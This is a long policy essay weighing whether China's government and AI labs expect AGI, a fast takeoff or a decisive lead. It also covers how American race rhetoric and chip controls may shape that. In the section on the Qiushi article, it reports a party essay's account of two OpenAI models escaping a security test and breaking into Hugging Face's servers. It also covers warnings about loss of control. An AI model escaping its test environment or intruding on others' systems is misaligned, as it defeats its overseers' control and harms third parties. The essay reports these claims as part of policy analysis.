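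A latecomer in AI would have some advantages over Stalin's scientists, who had to build mines and reactors to turn a stolen design into a bomb, whereas a spy who copied a trained model would have the finished product. Running the model at scale would still take many chips, which might be as hard to get quickly as uranium was in 1945. A state that already had the chips could catch up in weeks if its rival's security was bad enough for it to steal the model.

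The latecomer would first have to notice that it was behind. Hiroshima, Sputnik and AlphaGo were public events that officials could see. Faster AI research inside a laboratory might produce nothing comparable for months, and the clues would be more like those of 1941 and 1942, such as a secret report that seemed too good to be true or scientists who had suddenly stopped publishing. Stalin did not act on clues like these until after Hiroshima, and he still had four years to catch up.

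## Documents, spending and statements: what China's state and labs expect

Whether China would repeat Stalin's delay depends on what its leaders and AI companies expect now. Western writers usually portray China as a skeptic that wants useful AI in its factories and has little interest in superintelligence. The government's plans mostly fit that description, but Chinese AI companies fit it less well than they used to, and in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal warned about an "intelligence explosion".

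### AI Plus and the five-year plan

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan called AI Plus to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Its main targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of potential users by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also aims for China to have an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" by 2035. It sets no target for AGI and doesn't use the term. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would have little reason to set targets for the use of AI agents in 2030.

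Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the plan reflects Xi Jinping's view that AI can improve a huge number of industries. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of interviews, he says that Americans treat every new result as a sign of how close AGI is, while Chinese leaders judge results without assuming that it is close. He adds that these leaders still care far more about AI than about any other technology. Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports similar views inside China. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, says that getting AI to everyone matters more to China than chasing AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, largely agrees.

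The five-year plan of March 2026 tells officials to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI), in a passage that also promotes robots, AI agents and models for particular industries. The Chinese term can also mean AI that handles many different tasks. The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, used the term in 2023, and an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* then explained it in this more modest sense, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Translators at CSET have preferred "general purpose AI" because of this ambiguity. Qian argues that the more modest meaning can no longer be assumed, because the new plan lists the term separately from general-purpose models. But "explore" commits officials to very little, and AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary.

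Party writers also disagree with the American picture of what AI is. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay for a party journal, Yang (2026) calls AI a tool of production and not a separate "mind". He warns that myths about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgment, and wants China to stop copying the Western method of piling up chips and electricity.

### Whether Beijing is seeking AGI

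The fullest argument that AGI has become a national goal is the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which predates the new five-year plan. It starts with the 2017 national AI plan, which included research on "general" AI models. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for AGI. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power and look for new routes to AGI, and other provinces held competitions with subsidies for some winners. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. On this account, adoption and frontier research support each other. Adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, and research gives China capabilities that foreigners cannot cut off.

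Jamestown is right that adoption targets don't rule out an interest in AGI, but its evidence about Xi is thin. It finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech that did not use the term and calls his 2025 remarks a tacit endorsement. A leader who only wanted better industrial software could have said the same things. Some of the official "AGI" projects were also very small. ChinaTalk describes a funding round in which the industry ministry grouped AGI with humanoid robots and the metaverse. The ministry planned data centers of 1,024 chips when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

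ChinaTalk set out both cases in early 2025 as a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary skeptic, and it judged the skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. The Wire China counters that Beijing can focus on deployment and still take AGI seriously. Some developers see deployment as the way to reach AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes projects in that city whose developers hope contact with the whole range of human activity will make AI general and let it keep improving. A foreign analyst could easily mistake such a project for ordinary urban automation.

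But a government can seek AGI without expecting a fast takeoff or a decisive lead, and nothing in these documents suggests that Chinese leaders expect either.

### What Chinese AI companies say

DeepSeek changed this debate in January 2025 with R1, the first Chinese model that many people saw as a breakthrough at the frontier. Within weeks its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Allen Zhu, an investor who had called AGI's advocates "delusional", said DeepSeek was almost making him believe in AGI. The government seems to have been less impressed by Liang's message about AGI. Hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and the premier's annual report that year promoted AI in phones and computers.

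Liang has said publicly that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 shows that Liang is still devoted to building it. The leak is better evidence than a press interview, although founders have reasons to sound ambitious in front of investors too. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* reports that China's state semiconductor fund was negotiating that month to lead a financing round for DeepSeek. It would be the fund's first public investment in a Chinese developer of large language models.

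Alibaba has a more ambitious goal. In September 2025 its chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Earlier that year he had made a commercial case for AGI, arguing that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most of what people do would create the world's largest industry. A company can believe this without expecting AGI to give any state a military advantage.

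Chinese companies now also talk openly about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu (also called Z.ai), a Beijing company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told senior policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She said developers could already see a practical way to achieve it, according to *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026).

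Other organizations do similar work without calling it recursive self-improvement. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers tend to see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said in 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian, who points out that neither used the term, doesn't think they were hiding anything. Any AI company wants cheaper code and faster research, so it may build much of the feedback loop without expecting an intelligence explosion.

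Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he is "an outlier" in thinking that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He cites the stated goals of DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot, and what other companies have told investors. He also says that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and build on their work. If so, they probably don't think a few months' lead would be decisive, because if it were, following would be a losing strategy. The writer jacquesthibs similarly has the impression that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence; Wu is an obvious exception.

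### AGI through robots

Many Chinese researchers expect AGI but not a sudden takeoff, because they think general intelligence requires contact with the physical world. Qian describes a loop that many of them mention in whole or in part. Developers first build a "brain" that can handle language and images. They add a world model, which predicts how the surroundings will respond to an action, and then connect the system to a body. The robot acts, compares the result with its prediction, and updates its model before acting again.

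Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered this field in China in the 1980s, expects three stages, in which language models interact with people, then AI agents with a virtual world, and finally robots with the physical one. But DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao thinks large models will remain the foundation for everything else. Still, Qian finds that while many people at American companies present automated coding as sufficient on its own, Chinese researchers rarely do.

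This difference matters for the speed of takeoff because robots break down and need time to move and collect data. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose each improvement cycle makes a system 10 percent better. After a year, a system that completes one cycle a week would be about 140 times as good as when it started, while one that needs three months per cycle would be less than 1.5 times as good.

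Qian suggests that each country's idea of AGI follows from what it already has. China has a strong robotics industry but too few advanced chips, so its companies have good reason to favor a theory in which factories and robots matter more than computing power. The United States has plenty of chips but weaker manufacturing, so a theory in which a software breakthrough is enough suits its companies. Qian doesn't accuse either side of insincerity, and she thinks that in China the chip shortage, the government's priorities and real conviction have probably developed together.

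If she is right, China might find the American theory more convincing once it had enough chips, so looser export controls could both strengthen its AI program and persuade it of that theory. Qian also warns that each side may fail to recognize what the other is building. Americans who listen for talk of an intelligence explosion could miss a Chinese lab that was automating its own research under the label "AI Plus".

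### Money, chips and state direction

Chinese companies spend much less on AI than American ones. In early 2025 Alibaba announced the largest AI infrastructure investment yet by a private Chinese company, about $52.4 billion over three years, or $17.5 billion a year. According to ChinaTalk, capital spending in 2024 was $77.8 billion at Amazon, $75.6 billion at Microsoft and $52.6 billion at Google. Together, the three spent almost 12 times what Alibaba planned to spend each year. The Bank of China promised a further $28 billion a year for five years, but spread it across chips, data, robotics, new materials and much else. Stargate, an American project to build data centers for advanced AI, intended to spend $100 billion a year.

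China could be spending less because it doubts that AGI is near, or because it can't get the chips. In the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, people working in Chinese AI repeatedly said that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones. Chinese companies still train their best models largely on advanced foreign hardware, which they access through partners abroad.

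A chip shortage makes low spending much less informative. Suppose an analyst gives a 30 percent chance that Beijing is a believer. If chips were plentiful, perhaps 10 percent of believers and 80 percent of doubters would spend as little as China does, so China's low spending would cut the estimate to about 5 percent. If the shortage meant that 70 percent of believers and 90 percent of doubters would spend that little, the estimate would fall only to 25 percent.

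China's use of the chips it can get is more revealing. ChinaTalk's skeptic notes that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centers, many of them partly idle. A government in a hurry could have pooled them, as Beijing does in *AI 2027*. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* points out that China also refused to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration made them available. China would probably have bought them if it expected the race to end within three years. If it expected a long contest, it had reason to refuse them to protect its own chipmakers, although Beijing may also have worried about security flaws in American chips.

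These choices suggest that the government's doubt is real and doesn't come only from the shortage. The companies that rent foreign hardware seem to want far more computing power than they can get at home, but they could want it for ordinary commercial reasons as well as for AGI.

Beijing steers its AI companies closely without rushing them. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for a license to offer it to the public. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". In the United States, private companies provide most of the money for AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic openly describe automated AI research as their route to more powerful systems.

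China's leading companies also give many of their models away, which would be an odd choice for a country that expected a small lead to be decisive. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* (2026) says this is because Beijing sees AI as a normal technology and a good export, though he thinks events could prove this view "spectacularly wrong" within three months. Lab leaders told the Asia Society that the government had not pressed them to stop, but press reports said it was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models. Such restrictions would be a better sign than another speech that Beijing's view was changing, because Chinese companies would lose foreign users as a result.

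### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), an article on the global governance of AI. The article says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

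According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy. The Chinese phrase is slightly looser than the English one, and some Chinese readers take it to mean a burst of intelligence. The warning is one sentence in a long article, at the end of a list of risks that includes deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing proposes more international cooperation and doesn't suggest that China slow down.

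Party outlets had already been discussing loss of control, so the article was less of a break than it first seemed. In July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), an essay on *Qiushi*'s website, described how two OpenAI models had escaped from a security test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong quoted both the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent, and Yann LeCun, who dismisses such fears. Zhong sided with those who see a real risk and blamed lax American attitudes to safety. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that by September officials had been preparing for some of these risks. Beijing still rejected American calls for a slowdown, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao,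 2026).

According to ChinaTalk, party media usually publish articles explaining an important policy announcement, so these articles can help show how much authority a new phrase has. On 1 December, *People's Daily* ran an essay on keeping AI safe and controllable, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang, 2026). It lists loss of control among the risks and calls for monitoring, audits and human backup for high-risk systems, but does not mention an intelligence explosion. This suggests that "intelligence explosion" had not become the party line. This is weak evidence, because only two weeks had passed and Zhang runs a provincial academy, not a national ministry.

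Even if Xi had approved every word, the *Qiushi* article would show only that he feared an accident, not that he expected anyone to gain a decisive lead. It also criticizes export controls and exclusive clubs of rich countries, and praises a new AI organization in Shanghai that China promotes. The article's warning about human survival supports both positions, so Beijing had a reason to publish it whatever its leaders believed.

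Xi's own public position is more conventional. In a July speech to the World AI Conference, he said that AI should always stay under human control and compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) quotes and praises the speech, and its examples of running fast are new uses of AI in industry and services.

### Why American claims had not caused a crisis

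Harry Krejsa, a former White House cyber official, has asked why American claims about AI have not already destabilized relations with China. Some of these claims are extreme. Sheehan recalls Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that it would be "all over" if the United States lost AI to China, because a Chinese superintelligence could disable American cyber and nuclear forces. If Chinese leaders expected the same from American AI, under the threshold model they would be considering sabotage or war.

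The most likely explanation is that Chinese leaders don't expect it. Sheehan says nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and Chinese generals may too. Beijing may also see some of the American talk as advertising. In *China's AI Strategy*, for example, the scholar Di Dongsheng compares the AI boom to the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. Or Chinese leaders may accept that AGI is coming and trust their companies to follow quickly. A third possibility is that they are alarmed and have hidden their response, but China's scattered chips and its refusal of the H20 make this less likely.

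All these explanations are consistent with a calm relationship, but they differ on what could end it. A government that thinks the Americans are exaggerating might change its mind after an undeniable demonstration. One that relies on following the American lead could tolerate the same demonstration and become alarmed only when it lost access to foreign chips and could no longer keep up. One that trusts its nuclear deterrent might ignore both the demonstration and the loss of chips, but react to signs that AI could find its submarines. The calm of 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how Beijing would behave if American AI progress visibly accelerated.

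### A judgment in December 2026

Official documents show what the state rewards and which words are safe to use. They can understate interest in AGI, because Chinese scientists who want support for AGI research describe it as a contribution to AI Plus. Companies can overstate their interest in AGI to attract investors. No published text shows how likely Xi thinks a fast takeoff is, and his speeches may be as poor a guide to his views as Mao's were to his views on the atomic bomb.

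The evidence is good enough for a rough judgment if we separate the groups and the three claims that a believer accepts.

| Group | AGI soon | Fast takeoff | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | A possibility to explore, with no known date | Little sign, apart from the *Qiushi* article | No public sign |
| Ministries | A research topic, well behind adoption | Little sign | No public sign |
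| Leading labs | A stated goal at DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba | Divided, with more talk of self-improvement in 2026 | Little sign, since many expect to follow quickly |
| Researchers | Many expect AGI, but on varied timelines | Mostly doubtful, often because they think AGI needs robots | Rarely part of the discussion |

China's leaders probably still doubt that AI will take off quickly or give anyone a decisive advantage, but it is no longer safe to assume they dismiss AGI. This judgment is firmer for the ministries, whose targets and budgets are partly public, than for Xi and the few people around him.

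Researchers' views are harder to summarize. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing organization Concordia AI, told The Cognitive Revolution that China's AI community thinks less about timelines and intelligence explosions than the American one does. But some of its members take superintelligence very seriously. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that safety should come first in any attempt to build it.

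The leadership could also change its mind before any published plan showed it. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo at a meeting chaired by Xi. Zheng is a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world. If researchers like him came to expect a faster, software-driven takeoff, Xi could hear about it at a closed meeting years before the next five-year plan.

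## Race rhetoric and the calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI

If China's leaders still doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive lead, Americans who say that China is racing to AGI are at best premature. Saying so could also push China to race, by frightening Beijing or convincing it that there is a prize to win. Americans have made the claim in several forms since 2017, usually with good evidence that China wants to lead in AI but little evidence that it is pursuing AGI as a route to dominance.

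### From an AI race to an AGI race

Race rhetoric dates from China's 2017 national AI plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation of how technology companies have used it. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

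In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and the government to tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment. China's plans and resources were real, but they would have looked much the same if Beijing had wanted only better weapons and factories, not AGI.

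In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, says the government mainly justified this on military grounds, such as supercomputers that could model weapons and China's policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. The policy drew on an idea from AI safety researchers that the way to control AI is to control chips. They had first worried about misuse by anyone, and the focus on China came later. Transformer reports that worry about AGI was already part of the motive, a month before ChatGPT came out.

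After ChatGPT, more officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to build it would dominate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case to a wide audience in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of chips and power stations. He also warned that the Chinese Communist Party would start to take AGI seriously, a forecast which implied that it was not yet racing to build it.

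### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give the project top priority for supplies. All 12 commissioners approved the report. It defined AGI in a single sentence both as AI "as good as or better than" people in every area of thought and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so it wasn't clear what would count as winning. Tong noted in the Reuters article *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission offered no specific investment strategies.

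One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, but the report itself did not show this. It found that China was advancing rapidly in AI with mixed success, while the United States led in computing power and advanced chips. In almost 800 pages, it mentioned AGI only where it recommended the project.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, explained his reasoning in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they had thought. Preparing for surprises is sensible, but by this reasoning no finding about China could count against the project. Asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, and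 that the United States would have to confront the risks along the way.

The commission has since given more attention to other contests. In 2025 it asked Congress for a quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026) warned that China's factories were producing data that could give it an advantage in AI even if chip controls worked. By August Kuiken was calling a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported. Someone who holds the diffusion view could share these worries, which are about adoption.

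In November 2026, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned of a danger that doesn't depend on AGI, which is that cheap Chinese models were spreading through the American economy as Huawei's network equipment once had. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models, which fits the view that Chinese labs are content to be fast followers.

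### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about China

According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules. OpenAI argued that the right policies would help "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevail over autocratic AI built by the Communist Party. That argument is a reason to prefer an American victory, but it is not evidence that Beijing has entered a race to AGI.

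Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, puts the best Chinese models at least several months behind American ones. It argues that Chinese companies stay close by getting American chips, either smuggled or rented in foreign data centers, and by using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own on them. In one case, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If Washington closes both routes, Anthropic thinks democracies could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

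Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest for advantage. But it also calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and expects a lead in chips to compound into a lasting lead in AI. A Chinese official reading the paper would probably pay more attention to the talk of a breakaway than to the objection to "race". The evidence shows that Chinese companies want to match the best models and that the state uses AI for repression and war. But it is little help in judging whether Beijing expects a fast takeoff, and Anthropic notes that Chinese policy gives high priority to adopting AI.

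Jeffrey Ding disputes the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He points out that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, whereas the company now expects it by 2028. Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States if their models were equally good, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. His argument about recursive self-improvement is less convincing because it relies mainly on an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all their code and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning it up. That experiment is weak evidence of what much better AI could do.

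### Who gains from the claim

Many American companies have cited competition with China to argue for policies and spending they already wanted. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, ran a website, paid for by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defense contracts. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race framing a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage.

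Anthropic and Nvidia agree that America is in a rivalry with China but disagree about what to do. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, so officials should be wary of taking either company's word about China. Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats.

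But a claim can be true even if a company profits from it, and Transformer accepts that some people who make this claim sincerely believe it. Transformer also has a relevant connection, because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research organizations that shaped Biden's policy.

Transformer's article includes no replies from the companies to the charge of self-interest, but Anthropic defends its position in its paper. It argues that a close race would push companies and governments to skip safety measures, so a large American lead would be safer. Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The race models partly support Anthropic's argument, since a leader is most tempted to cut corners when its rival is close behind. But they don't show that the United States can gain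 a large lead without provoking China to close it.

### Chip controls as a message and a provocation

Export controls are a costlier signal than speeches because American companies lose sales. The Cairo Review puts the damage to the global chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. But Beijing could not easily tell whether Washington imposed the controls because it expected AGI or because it feared better Chinese missiles, and Washington emphasized the military reason.

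Whether the chip controls make sense depends largely on how soon AI changes the balance of power. ChinAI warns that they may speed up the growth of an independent Chinese chip industry, which would matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to change that balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls bring the United States a gain of 30 if AI becomes decisive before China can make its own advanced chips, and a loss of 20 if AI becomes decisive later. The controls are then worthwhile only if the chance of the earlier outcome is above 40 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 60 percent would expect an average gain of 10 for the United States, while someone who puts it at 20 percent would expect an average loss of 10.

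The United States banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then reversed the ban, and later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the country has not consistently been racing.

The chip controls have had clearer effects as a provocation. China retaliated by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

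Anthropic replies that China's main chip programs began years before the controls and still haven't produced a serious rival to American chips. Executives at Chinese AI companies also complain about the chip shortage. This shows that the controls have slowed China's AI companies and didn't start its drive for self-sufficiency, though the controls may have made that drive more urgent.

### How talk of a race could start one

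In 2018 researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it discourages careful discussion and cooperation. A real race also increases the pressure to neglect safety and the risk of conflict, and winning one could concentrate power. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also worked on the research behind Transformer's article, has since written that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

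For such talk to start a race, several things have to happen in turn, and each can be checked.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Americans announce a race | They do so before they have evidence of a Chinese AGI drive | They had solid evidence of one beforehand |
| Beijing infers a threat or a prize | Chinese officials cite American claims about AGI as a reason to act | They dismiss the claims, or cite only chip controls, American products and domestic needs |
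| Beijing mobilizes | It pools chips or starts a crash program soon after the claims | Its spending and projects follow earlier plans |
| The mobilization confirms the announcement | Americans cite it as proof of the race | They cite progress that would have happened anyway |

The American claims pass the first test fairly well. China did have a plan in 2017, but its goal was to lead in AI. The USCC called for a race to AGI without showing that China was racing to build it.

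The evidence that Beijing drew a conclusion from these claims is weaker. The Cairo Review says Chinese officials certainly know the American argument about decisive advantage but have probably not thought through its implications. Guancha treated the USCC's August paper as hype from a hawkish body, and quoted an analyst saying that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral investigator. American products seem to make a stronger impression. When Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

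Most of China's main decisions on AI have explanations other than American race rhetoric. The 2017 plan came before most of that rhetoric and helped to cause it. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT came out. China imposed the mineral bans in response to trade restrictions, and AI Plus, which doesn't mention AGI, is aimed at domestic growth. The line in the 2026 five-year plan about exploring paths to AGI is the hardest to explain. By then Chinese officials had seen American AGI rhetoric, chip controls, ChatGPT and DeepSeek's success, and it's unclear from the text which of these influenced them.

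Timing can't settle the matter either, because the first broad chip controls came less than two months before ChatGPT, and the USCC's proposal came about two months before DeepSeek's R1. A Chinese budget request or leadership speech that cited the proposed Manhattan Project as a reason to spend more on AGI would be better evidence. China has made no concerted move to pool its chips, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state drive to AGI.

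Americans have nevertheless treated Chinese progress as confirmation of a race. When DeepSeek released R1, the White House adviser David Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive. R1 was impressive, but a company could have built it for commercial reasons even if Washington had never mentioned a race. If Americans count every good Chinese model as proof of a race, their claim will seem to come true even if Beijing never responds to it.

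American chip controls have clearly led to Chinese retaliation. American talk about AGI has not yet visibly drawn China into a race for it, but Rendall and colleagues warn that it could if the race narrative takes hold.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. For the sake of argument, they accept the motivating assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this and put their own survival first.

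Under these assumptions, a rival has good reason to attack or steal before the leader gains a decisive advantage. The leader gains little by racing if the rival's spies can copy its work, and the rival is more likely to use force if they can't. The leader could also lose control of its system. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve too fast for any rival to keep up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the leader kept control, the company, official or agency in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over its own country too, and could use it to end the American democracy that the race was meant to defend.

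Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the RAND model's prisoner's dilemma in favor of a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Two entries in their table are reversed if read in the usual order, but the text makes the meaning clear.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Even inspections that are far from perfect could provide that much confidence.

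The result depends on racing alone being worth only 2. A government confident it could avoid war and control its system might value racing alone at 12, and would then race whatever its rival did. Aschenbrenner was similarly optimistic. He thought a healthy lead would let the United States slow down for safety when necessary and then set the terms of an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not attack first.

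A belief gap makes the trap less immediate, because a rival that doubts superintelligence has no reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman answer that the leader then has no reason to race either, since it was racing only because it feared its rival. This is a strong reply to anyone who says the United States must race because China is racing. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who expected China to take superintelligence seriously later, and against a government that wants superintelligence for its own advantage. The dangers of losing control and of concentrated power remain even if the rival never takes superintelligence seriously.

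In another of their examples, the United States' decision depends on how likely it thinks China is to build superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence, so building it carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. If China is instead a doubter and the chance is only 5 percent, the United States should hold back. But if American officials announce a race and the announcement raises the chance to 15 percent, building becomes the better choice, and the officials will seem to have been right all along.

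Katzke and Futerman think states could verify a ban on superintelligence because a project to build it would stand out from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. This is plausible for a project centered on an enormous data center. Verification would be harder if AGI grew out of robots and industrial software, as many Chinese researchers expect.

### If China is competing anyway

People who defend talk of a race can reply that the competition is real. China has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI, its armed forces buy commercial models, and its companies go to great lengths to get American chips. This justifies guarding models and chips carefully, but it doesn't show that there is a single prize. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds Chinese developers competing along other lines, and a state can fall behind in adoption or exports and still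 recover.

They can also reply that softer language in Washington would do little to slow a rival that had already decided to race to AGI. China began its chip programs before the export controls, and Stalin did not need American speeches to understand what the atomic bomb could do. Beijing can likewise see American data centers and use American models.

The evidence so far suggests that China's government has not decided whether to race for AGI, and rhetoric matters more to a government that is still deciding. American rhetoric also affects the debate inside China. The US AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It came out in July 2025, a few days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting in the city said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were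 arguing for safety guardrails. Washington could have funded the same chips, data centers and security without declaring a race for dominance.

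## When AI labs and their own governments expect different things

The US administration that declared a race for AI dominance in July 2025 included senior advisers who did not expect AGI soon, although the companies building the best American models did. Models of an AI race usually assign each state a single belief about when AGI will arrive, but the United States had at least two, held by companies that chose what to build and officials who chose whether to interfere.

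### What companies and officials said

In 2025 the companies were already describing AI's contribution to AI research. In May, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a way to cut those models' training time by 1 percent. In June, Sam Altman of OpenAI called the help researchers were getting from AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's Amodei had forecast transformative AI by 2027 before either statement.

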